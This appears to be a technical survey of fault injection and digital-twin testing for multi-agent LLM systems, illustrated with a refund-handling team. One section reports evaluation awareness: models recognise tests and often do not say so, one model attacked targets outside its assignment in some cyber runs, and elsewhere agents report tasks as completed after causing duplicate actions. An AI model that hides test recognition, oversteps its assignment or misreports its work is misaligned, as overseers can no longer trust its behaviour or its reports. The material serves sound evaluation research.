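Tao and colleagues propose, as future work, that engineers update the twin when their mismatch score passes a limit instead of on a fixed schedule. The refund shop could similarly add an alarm to its nightly checks for when too many of the day's refunds end differently in the copy.

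Any such check detects a change only after it has happened, and only if some recorded case depends on it. If the payment service changed how it handles gift cards, but no customer returned a gift-card purchase for a month, the nightly checks would keep passing. Occasional requests from a test account would help, but only with the rare cases somebody thought to test.

### When the model recognises the test

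Unlike an aircraft in a simulator, a language model may notice that the shop isn't real. It might then check every report with unusual care because it expects to be graded, or pay without checking because no real money is at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that good behaviour in a test may not reflect the model's behaviour elsewhere, and that careless behaviour may come from a mistaken belief that the setting is a toy.

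Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite this result and measure how well newer models recognise tests when asked. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of three companies' model families. Because the question draws attention to testing, Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

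Models also often recognise tests without being prompted. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At its highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

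The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed an internal signal of test recognition in Opus 4.6, which moderately increased misaligned behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both results can be true, because a model does not always say when it has recognised a test.

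The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem when it tested Astra with language models imitating all of its tools. On difficult cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks.

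One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's use of its models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue from there while a language model imitated the tools. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, so the ranking did not depend on those tasks.

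The shop's engineers could likewise start from real customer conversations, with private details replaced, and use a judge model to try to tell runs in the copy from runs in the live shop. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family, because each family's writing style affects how much its transcripts look like tests.

The engineers should also count how often agents mention being tested, separately for clean and faulted runs. If an injected fault looks artificial, the agents may recognise the test only in the faulted runs. The difference between the runs would then reflect both the fault and the agents' awareness of being tested. One agent could also pass its suspicion on to the others in a message. Counting mentions will miss agents that recognise the test without saying so. Methods that look for recognition inside a model need access to its internals,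 which a company renting a closed model doesn't have.

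## How are disturbances injected, and how is their effect measured?

Once the copied shop behaves enough like the real one, the engineers can disturb it. Suppose they want to know what the team does when the verifier never learns about the earlier $60 refund. That information could be lost at several places between the order database and the verifier, and which agents have a chance to notice depends on where it is lost.

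### From the network link to the prompt

The lowest injection point is the network link between two machines. Zhou and colleagues mention NetEm, a network emulator that can drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt the packets that carry a message. These faults are realistic, but checksums and resending usually deal with them before they reach an agent. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted packets, they recorded no case of an agent accepting a corrupted message. Packet faults are therefore useful for testing timers and retries, but they are a poor way to remove a clause about $60 from a message.

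Testers can also inject faults into the calls that each agent makes. In a model call, the harness sends text to the model's provider and receives a reply, so a fault there changes what the agent writes. In a tool call, a fault changes what the agent learns about the world. For example, the order database might return the grinder's record without its refund history.

Zhou and colleagues inject faults one level above these calls, in the messages between agents: action requests, observations and evidence handoffs. They leave the initial task alone, because without it the agents may never start working together. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also injects faults at guardrails, the checks that block forbidden actions, and sends some requests to the wrong agent or tool.

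The highest point is the prompt, the full text that a model reads before it acts, which the harness may have shortened.

The remedy for a missing clause depends on where it was lost. If the database omits the refund, the worker's report is accurate as far as the worker can tell, and only another query would help. If the clause disappears from the message to the verifier, the worker still has the information and could supply it on request. If the harness trims the verifier's prompt, the message log will show a complete report, even though the model received only part of it.

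Trying every fault at every point takes many runs, so engineers need a way to choose which faults to inject. Lineage-driven fault injection, a technique from distributed data management, starts from a correct outcome and works backwards through the steps it depended on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that this principle also applies to agents. For the $80 refund, engineers would trace back from the payment through the verifier's finding and the worker's report to the database's reply. They could leave the message thanking the customer for their patience until later, because the refund did not depend on it.

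### The interceptor

An interceptor is software that sits between sender and receiver and can alter whatever passes. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a function that takes a message m and the relevant state S of the system, and returns an altered pair:

φ(m, S) = (m′, S′)

The function depends on the kind of fault and its parameters, such as the length of a delay. The message m includes its text, sender, recipient, task and time. The state S includes the queue of undelivered messages. Removing the clause about the $60 changes only m. Delaying the report by ten seconds keeps it in the queue longer but doesn't change its text. To deliver last week's report instead of today's, the interceptor needs a stored copy of the old one, which is also part of S.

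The interceptor acts after the sender has finished the message and before the receiver reads it, so the agents' models, instructions and code don't change. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to tool calls. Its program, MCP-Injector, works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. The program reads each call, selects a fault or none, forwards the call to the real tool, alters the reply if the fault requires it, and logs what it did. To imitate a tool that never answers, it withholds the reply.

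Before a run, the engineers choose the link, the fault, and the fault's start time, frequency and duration. For example, they might remove the last sentence from the worker's reports to the verifier. The fault might start with the first report that mentions an earlier refund, affect 30% of such reports, and continue until the run ends. MCP-Injector offers permanent faults, such as an expired password, which recur on every matching call, transient faults, which occur once, and intermittent faults, which stop and recur.

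Frequency can mislead when it applies to each step. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults with a fixed probability λ at each eligible tool step and points out that longer tasks are more likely to meet at least one. If the steps are independent, the probability over n steps is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

If each step has a 10% chance of a fault (λ = 10%), a three-step refund has a 27% chance of encountering at least one, and a ten-step refund has a 65% chance. Longer tasks would therefore look more fragile even if each fault did the same harm. Engineers can avoid this by injecting exactly one fault per run. *AgentCheck* (2026) records a clean run and replays it with a single tool response altered.

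MCP-Injector's random choices depend on both the seed and the agent's previous tool calls, so reusing a seed does not always reproduce them. If the worker makes an extra query in one run, the next fault may hit a different call. The log therefore has to record both the fault the engineers planned and the one that occurred.

Engineers also have to decide which faults to imitate. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that provide MCP tools. They used a language model to classify the discussions, and two researchers checked a sample. In the mix, 71.2% of faults are explicit error messages, 19.1% are wrong or unusable replies without an error message, and 9.7% are delays or missing replies. Of all the faults, 91.3% are permanent. These are shares of reported problems, and people are more likely to report lasting faults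 than passing ones, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test. The refund shop's incident records would be a better guide to its own faults.

### Matching clean runs with faulted runs

An interceptor can disturb a system even when it injects nothing. Reading each message takes time, and the interceptor might change the formatting or drop an unusual character. If only the runs with injected faults passed through it, the engineers would mistake these side effects for the effect of the fault. Zhou and colleagues therefore send clean runs through the same interceptor, using an operation that returns every message unchanged.

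Iannillo and colleagues tested agents without the interceptor, with an inactive interceptor, and with injected faults. The inactive interceptor made no statistically significant difference in 18 comparisons. These comparisons could have missed a small effect, but the faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, far more than any effect the comparisons were likely to miss.

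The engineers also have to confirm that each fault reached its target. A run may end before the targeted message exists, or an agent may never make the targeted call. Zhou and colleagues scheduled faults in 16,200 runs and confirmed that 15,882 arrived. In the MCP-Injector study, 55 of the 450 runs meant to include a fault received none, 17 of them because the agent answered without calling any tools. Excluding these 55 runs, which had made the agents look more robust than they were, raised the measured fall in task completion from 60% to 67%.

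Excluding runs can bias the results, because the remaining runs may differ from the excluded ones. For instance, agents that skip their tools avoid tool faults but may give unsupported answers. Engineers should also exclude the matching clean runs and report how many pairs they removed.

Two runs can receive the same fault and fail for different reasons. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may show an agent the true record before the error has had an effect, only afterwards, or never. Suppose the shop pays $140 in two runs. In the first, the decision agent read the order's refund history before paying but ignored it. In the second, no agent saw the history again. The agent in the first run needs better instructions, while the agents in the second need another way to get the history, so the log should include what each agent saw after the fault.

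### AgentChaos: faults in the model's replies

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, injects faults at the model call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that the software engineering conference ASE 2026 has accepted their paper on it. According to the project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, AgentChaos intercepts replies in the part of the program that communicates with the model's provider. It requires no changes to the agents' code and logs both the original and altered replies.

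The tool has 65 fault configurations. Six types of fault (an error message, a timeout, an empty reply, a truncated reply, garbled characters and a wrong format) can affect either the text of a reply or the tool call in it. Each can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight more imitate compound problems, such as a delay followed by an error, and nine place a fault at a particular position in the run.

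Tan, Sun and colleagues tested four multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and measured the fall in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. One of the systems, MapCoder, passes work in sequence from planner to coder to debugger. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lost an average of 34 to 49 percentage points over the fault configurations, depending on the benchmark. The other three systems lost 7 to 25 points. A fifth system, a single agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but on a different and harder set of programming tasks. This figure is hard to compare with the others because a system can't lose more points than it scores in clean runs.

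MapCoder lost up to 62.39 points with a fault on every call and up to 86.36 points with compound faults in the text. A single early fault reduced success in a pipeline by up to 83.87%. One fault may appear more harmful than a fault on every call because the maxima come from different groups of faults, and the figure for faults on every call may average harsh faults with mild ones.

Truncated replies did the most harm, while garbled characters caused a drop of less than 7 points. An error message or a timeout is obvious, and the system usually tries again. But a truncated reply can look like a finished one, so the next agent builds on it. *AgentCheck* found a similar pattern in five single-agent set-ups. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 runs with tool-execution faults, but only 4.2 to 5.2 with data-quality faults.

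Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose. Existing methods identified the right type of fault in less than 53% of cases overall, but in only 4.3% of truncation cases. Random guessing among six equally common types would be right about 17% of the time, so the methods must have consistently attributed truncation to other causes. According to the project page, developers tend to blame the model's ability. An engineer who did that might buy a more expensive model when the problem was a length limit.

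In the project page's table, MapCoder loses the most with all four models tested, but the order of the other three systems changes. For example, the debating system MAD loses more than EvoMAC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less with GPT-5.2. The page also claims that the systems rank identically with all four models, which these results don't support.

For the refund team, truncating the worker's model reply would remove the $60 before the report was written, so comparing sent and received messages would show no difference. Model providers usually include a field stating why a reply ended, which a harness can check to catch replies that hit a length limit. A realistic test should set this field correctly, as one of the compound faults does by marking a truncated reply as having reached its limit.

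### EAST: faults in a simulated robot

The nearest published combination of a digital twin with systematic fault injection comes from robotics. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) test AI systems that control two robot arms in a simulator called RoboTwin 2.0. They call the simulator a digital twin, but their tests use no data feed from a physical robot, so by the stricter definition it is a replica. Unlike the refund team, each of the two systems tested is a single control model that turns camera images into arm movements, and only one of them takes written instructions.

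EAST injects eight kinds of fault. They hide an object from the cameras, remove the target from an instruction, swap two roles in an instruction, move an object, change its friction, override a gripper, delay one arm, or make one arm release an object before the other is ready to take it. The program fixes the whole list of tests before the first run, so early results can't influence the choice of later tests.

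Each test then receives one of six outcomes, which distinguish a failure of the test itself from a failure of the robot. The same outcomes would be just as useful in the shop.

| Outcome in EAST | Meaning | Possible equivalent in the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | The test equipment failed | The test server crashes |
| Invalid test | The records can't confirm the fault | The log doesn't show whether the report lost its clause |
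| No trigger | The fault occurred but the robot never met its effects | The customer withdraws the request before the verifier reads the report |
| Ordinary failure | The task failed without breaking a safety rule | The customer gets no refund |
| Defended | The robot met the danger and broke no safety rule | The verifier queries the database and the shop pays $80 |
| Safety failure | The robot met the danger and broke a safety rule | The shop pays $140 |

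Tian and colleagues first injected 1,600 faults, 200 of each kind, and confirmed that all of them took effect. The robot broke a safety rule in 43.7% of these runs, encountered the danger without breaking a rule in 33.2%, and only failed the task in 23.1%. The early-release fault led to a safety failure in all 200 runs, but this fault is very close to the violation, so the result is weak evidence about the control models.

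In a later comparison, each selection method had a budget of 600 tests. EAST produced 515 valid tests. Of these, 182 exposed a safety failure, while random choice among sensible faults exposed failures in 197 tests and a simple rule in 248. Random choice also found 39 distinct patterns of failure, compared with 27 for EAST. EAST's advantage was coverage, as it produced valid tests for 63 of the 74 possible combinations of task, model and fault in every repetition, compared with 53 to 59 for random choice and 12 for the rule. For the refund team, a systematic list would likewise ensure that every link was tested, while random choice might find more kinds of failure with the same budget.

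In 82 of EAST's valid runs, the robot completed its task despite breaking a safety rule. In one, the original instruction was to put a container on a plate, and Tian and colleagues reversed it to ask for the plate on the container. The robot released an object in the wrong place, carried on, and eventually satisfied the original goal. A refund team that paid $140 and then took $60 back would also end with the right balance, although the customer might already have spent the money. Graders should therefore check the whole run as well as its final state.

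Tian and colleagues report no safety failures in 600 clean runs. But they count a safety failure only when the robot meets the danger that the test was designed to create, and clean runs don't contain that danger, so this result is weak evidence that undisturbed robots never break the same rules. They haven't repeated the tests on physical robots, where contact forces, sensors and timing may differ.

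### Formulas for robustness, detection and repair

Engineers need to decide what to measure after a fault is injected. Owotogbe's 2025 proposal for chaos engineering of agent teams lists response times, error rates, fault detection rates, processor and memory use, user experience, and effects on the business. The proposal is a research plan and has no experimental results on agents. Most of the planned measures describe the health of a service, so they could miss an overpayment, as a count of completed refunds per hour could.

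A more direct measure is the robustness score, the share of tasks solved in clean runs that the team still solves under a given fault. If C is the set of tasks solved in clean runs and F the set solved in faulted runs, then

R = (number of tasks in both C and F) ÷ (number of tasks in C)

Suppose the refund team handles 100 requests and succeeds on 80 of them in clean runs. When the worker's report loses its last clause, the team still succeeds on 52 of those 80, so the score R is 52 ÷ 80 = 65%. Zhou and colleagues instead measure clean-conditional loss, the share of tasks solved in clean runs that fail under the fault. When both measures use the same tasks, the loss is 1 − R, or 35% here.

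Both measures ignore the 20 requests that failed in the clean run. Some of these may succeed under the fault by luck. If five do, the team's overall success rate is (52 + 5) ÷ 100 = 57%, a fall of 23 percentage points from 80%. AgentChaos reports this kind of fall, which shows how many customers the fault affects overall. The robustness score makes it easier to compare teams with different clean success rates. For example, a fall of 10 points is a loss of one-eighth for a team that starts at 80%, but half for a team that starts at 20%.

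Neither measure shows how a run succeeded despite the disturbance. Suppose that in 40 of the 80 runs an agent or program signals that something is missing. In 30 of these, the verifier recovers the missing refund before passing on its finding, and all 30 end correctly, while the other 10 fail. Of the 40 runs without a signal, 22 still succeed, perhaps because the decision agent happens to look up the order, and 18 end in a wrong payment.

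| Measure | Formula | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | Successes under the fault ÷ tasks solved in clean runs, for those tasks only | 52 ÷ 80 = 65% |
| Clean-conditional loss | Failures under the fault ÷ tasks solved in clean runs, for those tasks only | 28 ÷ 80 = 35% |
| Detection rate | Runs with a signal ÷ runs that received the fault | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% |
| Local repair rate | Runs in which the receiver restores the information ÷ runs with a signal | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
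| Silent failure rate | Failures without a signal ÷ all failures | 18 ÷ 28 = 64% |
| Final success rate | Successes ÷ all runs that received the fault | 57 ÷ 100 = 57% |

The middle three rows use the 80 requests that succeeded in clean runs, and the last row uses all 100. Published rates often use different denominators. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, silent failures made up 20.7% of failures but only 15.6% of all faulted runs with complete detection records.

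Measuring detection also requires a comparison with clean runs. A verifier that called every report incomplete would detect every missing clause but also delay every honest refund, so the engineers should report how often it raises an alarm when nothing is missing. They should count a fault as repaired only if the agents restore the correct information, because a retry can fail. Zhou and colleagues warn that their own record of agents responding to faults doesn't establish that the agents restored it.

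### Why one clean run is not enough

The missing clause may have caused much less than the full 35% loss implied by the score of 65%, because a refund that is right in one run can be wrong in the next even without a fault. Suppose that each of the 100 requests has an 80% chance of success in every run without a fault. About 80 succeed in the first clean run. When the engineers repeat those 80 without a fault, about 64 succeed again, so the score is 64 ÷ 80 = 80%. Chance alone has produced a loss of 20%, and the missing clause accounts only for the further fall from 80% to 65%.

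The error comes from selecting tasks that succeeded in a single run. Some of them succeeded by luck and may fail in the next run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The average success rate isn't enough to correct for it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of success on each task, the expected score for a repeat without a fault is approximately

R₀ = (p₁² + p₂² + …) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + …)

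If 80 requests always succeed and 20 never do, the average success rate is 80% and R₀ is 100%. If half the requests always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, the average is still 80%, but R₀ is 85%. The engineers therefore have to compare clean runs with each other before comparing them with faulted runs. For Gupta's travel bookings without injected faults, R₀ was about 86%.

Scores on individual tasks can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs. The software started from an identical state each time, so the difference came from the agent. If a fault had been injected into the run that scored zero, it would have seemed very harmful even if it had no effect.

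### How many runs a comparison needs

With enough runs, the engineers can compare success rates directly, without first selecting the tasks that succeeded. The number they need depends on the size of the fall they want to detect. Tests commonly use a significance level of 5%, which means that a fault with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. They also aim for a power of 80%, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. A standard formula for the number of runs in each condition is

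n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the fault. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. For a fall from 90% to 80%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The engineers would need about 200 clean runs and 200 faulted ones to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. They would need nearly 700 of each to detect a fall from 90% to 85%, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

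*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives numbers that look much smaller because each run covers a whole benchmark. With the same significance and power, it estimates that 9 runs per agent are enough to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points, and 36 to detect an improvement of 1. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes the benchmark as 500 programming tasks, so 9 runs mean 4,500 attempts per agent.

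The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to resemble each other. Running the grinder refund 200 times would show little about how the team handles other refunds. The engineers should spread the runs over many kinds of refund and account for repetition when calculating uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues account for this repetition by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

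The cost also grows with the number of faults. Giving each of AgentChaos' 65 configurations 200 runs would take 13,000 faulted runs. Single agents in Agent-Diff cost $0.01 to $0.22 per run, so at that rate the total would be $130 to $2,860, and a team of agents would cost more. Testing more faults also produces more false alarms. Even if none of the 65 configurations had any effect, about three would appear to have one at the 5% level. Zhou et al. and Tian et al. both use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when there are many comparisons.

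## What does network latency do to a group of agents?

Network latency is the time a message takes to travel from sender to receiver. An agent waiting for a message usually does nothing in the meantime, so a late report often only delays the refund team, and the customer still gets the right $80. Lateness leads to a wrong result when something else happens before the message arrives. A deadline may pass, a program may give up and try again, somebody may change the order, or a message sent later may arrive first.

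### Delays, timeouts and partitions

A fixed delay adds the same time to every message, for example two seconds. Messages on a link stay in order, and engineers can allow for the extra time. A variable delay differs from message to message, so most replies may be quick while a few take minutes. A message can also arrive before one that was sent earlier.

Agents don't see the network itself. Network delay reaches them as a late message or a timeout, as it does in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. A timeout occurs when a program reaches a time limit and stops waiting, and it doesn't show whether the other side received the request or acted on it. In a partition, the network splits the team into groups that can't reach each other, although every agent is still working. The decision agent can't tell a verifier on the far side of a partition from a slow one.

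Whether a delay does harm can depend on the time limit. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) injected faults into the tools of a single agent that answered five simple questions, such as how to split a restaurant bill. The tests used three OpenAI models, the newest being o3, and limited each run to 60 seconds. When the tools were slow but still replied, all 45 runs ended correctly. When they never replied, 28 of 45 runs timed out and two gave a wrong answer. The other 15 ended correctly only because the agent never called the blocked tool and worked out the answer itself. A refund agent can't do this, because it has to look up what the shop has already paid.

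Tools that refused every call immediately, as a crashed service would, did less damage. The agents answered correctly in 31 of 45 runs, but in nine they gave a wrong answer without any warning. One question required today's date, and the two older models assumed it was 2023 when they couldn't reach the date tool. If an agent in the refund team made the same guess, it could misjudge whether the grinder is still within its refund period. The faults Iannillo injected lasted for the whole run, so the tests don't show how agents handle a brief interruption.

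### How rare timeouts add up

Suppose a complicated refund takes 40 calls to models and tools, one after another, and each call has a 1% chance of timing out. If the timeouts are independent, about 33% of runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) have at least one. To cut that share to 5%, engineers would have to reduce each call's chance of timing out to about 0.13%.

Automatic retries can reduce the number of stuck runs. If a second attempt also had a 1% chance of timing out, both attempts would fail for one call in 10,000, and only about 0.4% of runs would get stuck. The actual share is likely higher because timeouts tend to cluster. A service that is too busy to answer the first request will often be too busy for the second, and the retry adds to its load. Retries can also do harm when the call makes a payment rather than a database query.

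Small delays add up as well. If each of the 40 calls takes one second longer, the whole run takes 40 seconds longer and may miss a deadline, even though no single call came close to its own time limit.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose the shop pays refunds by bank transfer. At 10:00:00 the decision agent asks the payment service to send $80. The service accepts the request but is busy, and after 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout. The agent checks the order before retrying, finds only the earlier refund of $60, and sends the request again. The second payment goes through immediately. At 10:01:30 the service carries out the first request too, so the customer has received $220 for a $140 grinder.

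A service that refuses to refund more than the purchase price would have blocked the second $80 refund, but not a duplicate of the earlier $60 refund, because two $60 refunds total only $120.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested single agents on faults such as lost replies and delayed requests, over 25,930 runs in LIMBO, a simulated set of six services. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six frontier models in the study repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%.

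The network can also deliver one request twice, which led to a duplicate in 74% of runs. The agent receives an ordinary confirmation, so it has no reason to check. Across all faults, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate. LIMBO's refund action is designed to be safe to repeat, so these duplicates came from other actions, such as publishing posts and sending emails.

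Li proves that checking before a retry can't always prevent duplicates. If the first request never reached the service, the agent has to send it again or the customer gets nothing. But the agent can't tell a lost request from a late one until the late one takes effect. An agent that always completes the refund after a lost request will therefore pay twice whenever the first request is only late and takes effect after the retry.

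Waiting before checking helps if the engineers know the longest possible delay. With the 90-second delay, a program that waited two minutes before checking performed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a program that waited an hour did so in only 84%. Being able to check can also give agents false reassurance. They duplicated 28% to 31% of ordinary actions that they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't, because they usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check.

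The standard remedy is to give each request a unique identifier, called an idempotency key. The decision agent sends the same identifier with both attempts. The payment service stores it with the first payment and, when it arrives again, returns the original result without paying. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the possible responses to a timeout across the situations that the agent can't tell apart. For the refund, their comparison looks like this:

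| Choice after the timeout | The first payment failed | It is still in progress | It succeeded but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same identifier | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
| Retry with a new identifier or none | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Leave the case open | Not paid yet | Paid once | Paid once |
| Report the refund as done | Never paid | Paid once | Paid once |

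The first row holds only while the service remembers the identifier, which in RetryBench is 24 hours.

When Li let every action in LIMBO accept an identifier, the share of runs with duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9% for the four models tested, and the share with duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier after a late request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates in those runs came from agents that sent the first request without an identifier or changed the identifier for the retry.

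Agents can also pick the wrong identifier. Liu and colleagues put an invalid identifier in the prompt alongside the correct one. When they labeled the invalid one "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when they labeled it "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra retried safely every time. The refund team's messages may mention several refunds, so a weaker model could confuse the refunds' identifiers in the same way.

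In a team, it also matters who creates the identifier. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute it from the agent's name, the action, its contents and the current time period. That works while one agent handles its own retries. But if a partition cuts off the decision agent just after it has sent the payment request and a standby agent takes over, the standby would compute a different identifier because it has a different name, and the shop could pay twice. It would be safer for the shop to assign one identifier to each approved refund and have the harness pass it along in a fixed field, so no agent has to copy it into a report.

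Engineers should also check whether the software around the agents retries failed calls without reporting the failures to the agents. In LIMBO, a wrapper that repeated failed calls up to three times reduced the share of runs with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%. The agents never saw the original timeouts, so they had no chance to check.

### How the error reaches the agent

An agent's reaction to a timeout also depends on how the harness presents it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* reports how 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters responded to the same error shown in different places. In the first study, when a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, where agents normally find it, five of six models repeated the failed call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's message and removed the failed call from the conversation,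 the same five models almost always took the right next step.

This change had a serious side effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after permanent errors, such as denied permission. Even when the note told it not to call any tool again, it kept calling them in all 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the note came in a new user message after the failed call.

The refund shop's engineers therefore need to give an injected timeout the same wording and position as a timeout in the live system. Otherwise the agents may react in a way they never would in the shop.

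Advice that helps agents recover from failed queries can be dangerous for payments. According to the note given to models in these experiments, repeating a temporarily failed call was expected to succeed. The paper points out that agents should follow such advice only when a repeat is safe. Li found a related problem with a wrapper that included a notice that it would check before any retry. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator less often, and its rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

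### Old records and overtaking messages

A unique identifier prevents a second payment, but the first can still be wrong if it relies on old information. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents in games that keep running, defines action age as the time between an agent's observation and the moment its action takes effect. In a team, this age grows at every handoff. Suppose that after the worker reads the order, the worker, verifier and decision agent take 10 seconds each, and the three messages that lead to the payment take two seconds each. The payment then relies on a record that is 36 seconds old, or two minutes old if each message takes 30 seconds.

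An employee on the phone with the customer might refund another $20 in that time. The correct remaining sum is now $60, but the decision agent still pays $80. Mansoor and colleagues call this a stale conflict, in which a request was right for the state the agent saw, but somebody else has since changed it. Engineers can prevent this with a conditional write, where the worker passes on the order's version number and the payment service rejects the refund if the order has a newer version.

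Variable delay can also change the order in which messages arrive, which a fixed delay does not. Suppose the worker first reports that the grinder has no earlier refunds, then finds the $60 refund and sends a correction. The first report may arrive after the correction, and a verifier that trusts the most recent message will then approve $140. A check for missing content would not catch this, because both reports arrive complete and unaltered. The harness can prevent the error by numbering each sender's messages and putting them back in order before the verifier reads them.

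### When the clock runs while agents think

Agents also cause delays, because a language model may take seconds or minutes to reply. A simulator's clock therefore has to keep running while agents think. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) advances the clock by converting thinking time into simulator frames. If an agent thinks for four seconds in a simulator that runs at 30 frames per second, the simulated world advances 120 frames before the agent acts.

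*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from several companies in Meta's simulated smartphone, with apps for email, calendars, taxis and other services. The simulation's clock keeps running while a model generates text. In one time-sensitive task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Froger and colleagues also ran the time-sensitive tasks in a mode where generating text took no simulated time. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort solved 34.4% of them in that mode, but none when the clock kept running. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 26.7% to 8.1%.

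More reasoning helped GPT-5 with ordinary tasks and hurt it when time mattered:

| Reasoning effort of GPT-5 | Ordinary multi-step tasks solved | Time-sensitive tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Slow replies explain only part of the failures, since GPT-5 missed almost two-thirds of the time-sensitive tasks even when thinking took no time. Some tasks also needed several actions at nearly the same moment, but the harness allowed only one tool call per step. The scores above are for single agents, as Gaia2 has a separate set of tasks in which agents work together.

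These models date from 2025, but according to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), current agents still perform poorly even in simple environments that keep changing while they reason. The paper proposes training them against a running clock. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) instead combines quick reactions with slower planning. In three games, this combination did better than either method alone as the tasks became harder and time shorter. In the refund shop, a fast agent could similarly tell the customer that the refund is under review before the promised reply time expires, while the verifier takes as long as it needs.

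### One second of delay in a team of agents

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, measured how a delay affects a team of agents. Their tool, llmmas-otel, records every model call, tool call and message in a run and can disturb any of them. For example, it can delay messages on a chosen link or imitate a network partition by dropping every message between two groups of agents.

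They tested two systems on 30 programming tasks. One was a two-agent demonstration in which a planner sends a plan to a coder. The other was ChatDev, in which several agents discuss the design, coding and testing of a program. Each system attempted every task five times under each of three conditions, for 150 runs per condition: no fault, a delay of 1,000 milliseconds in the planner's first model call, and the same delay in the planner's message to the coder. Amplification is the extra run time divided by the injected delay, so a value of 1 means that one second of delay made the run one second longer.

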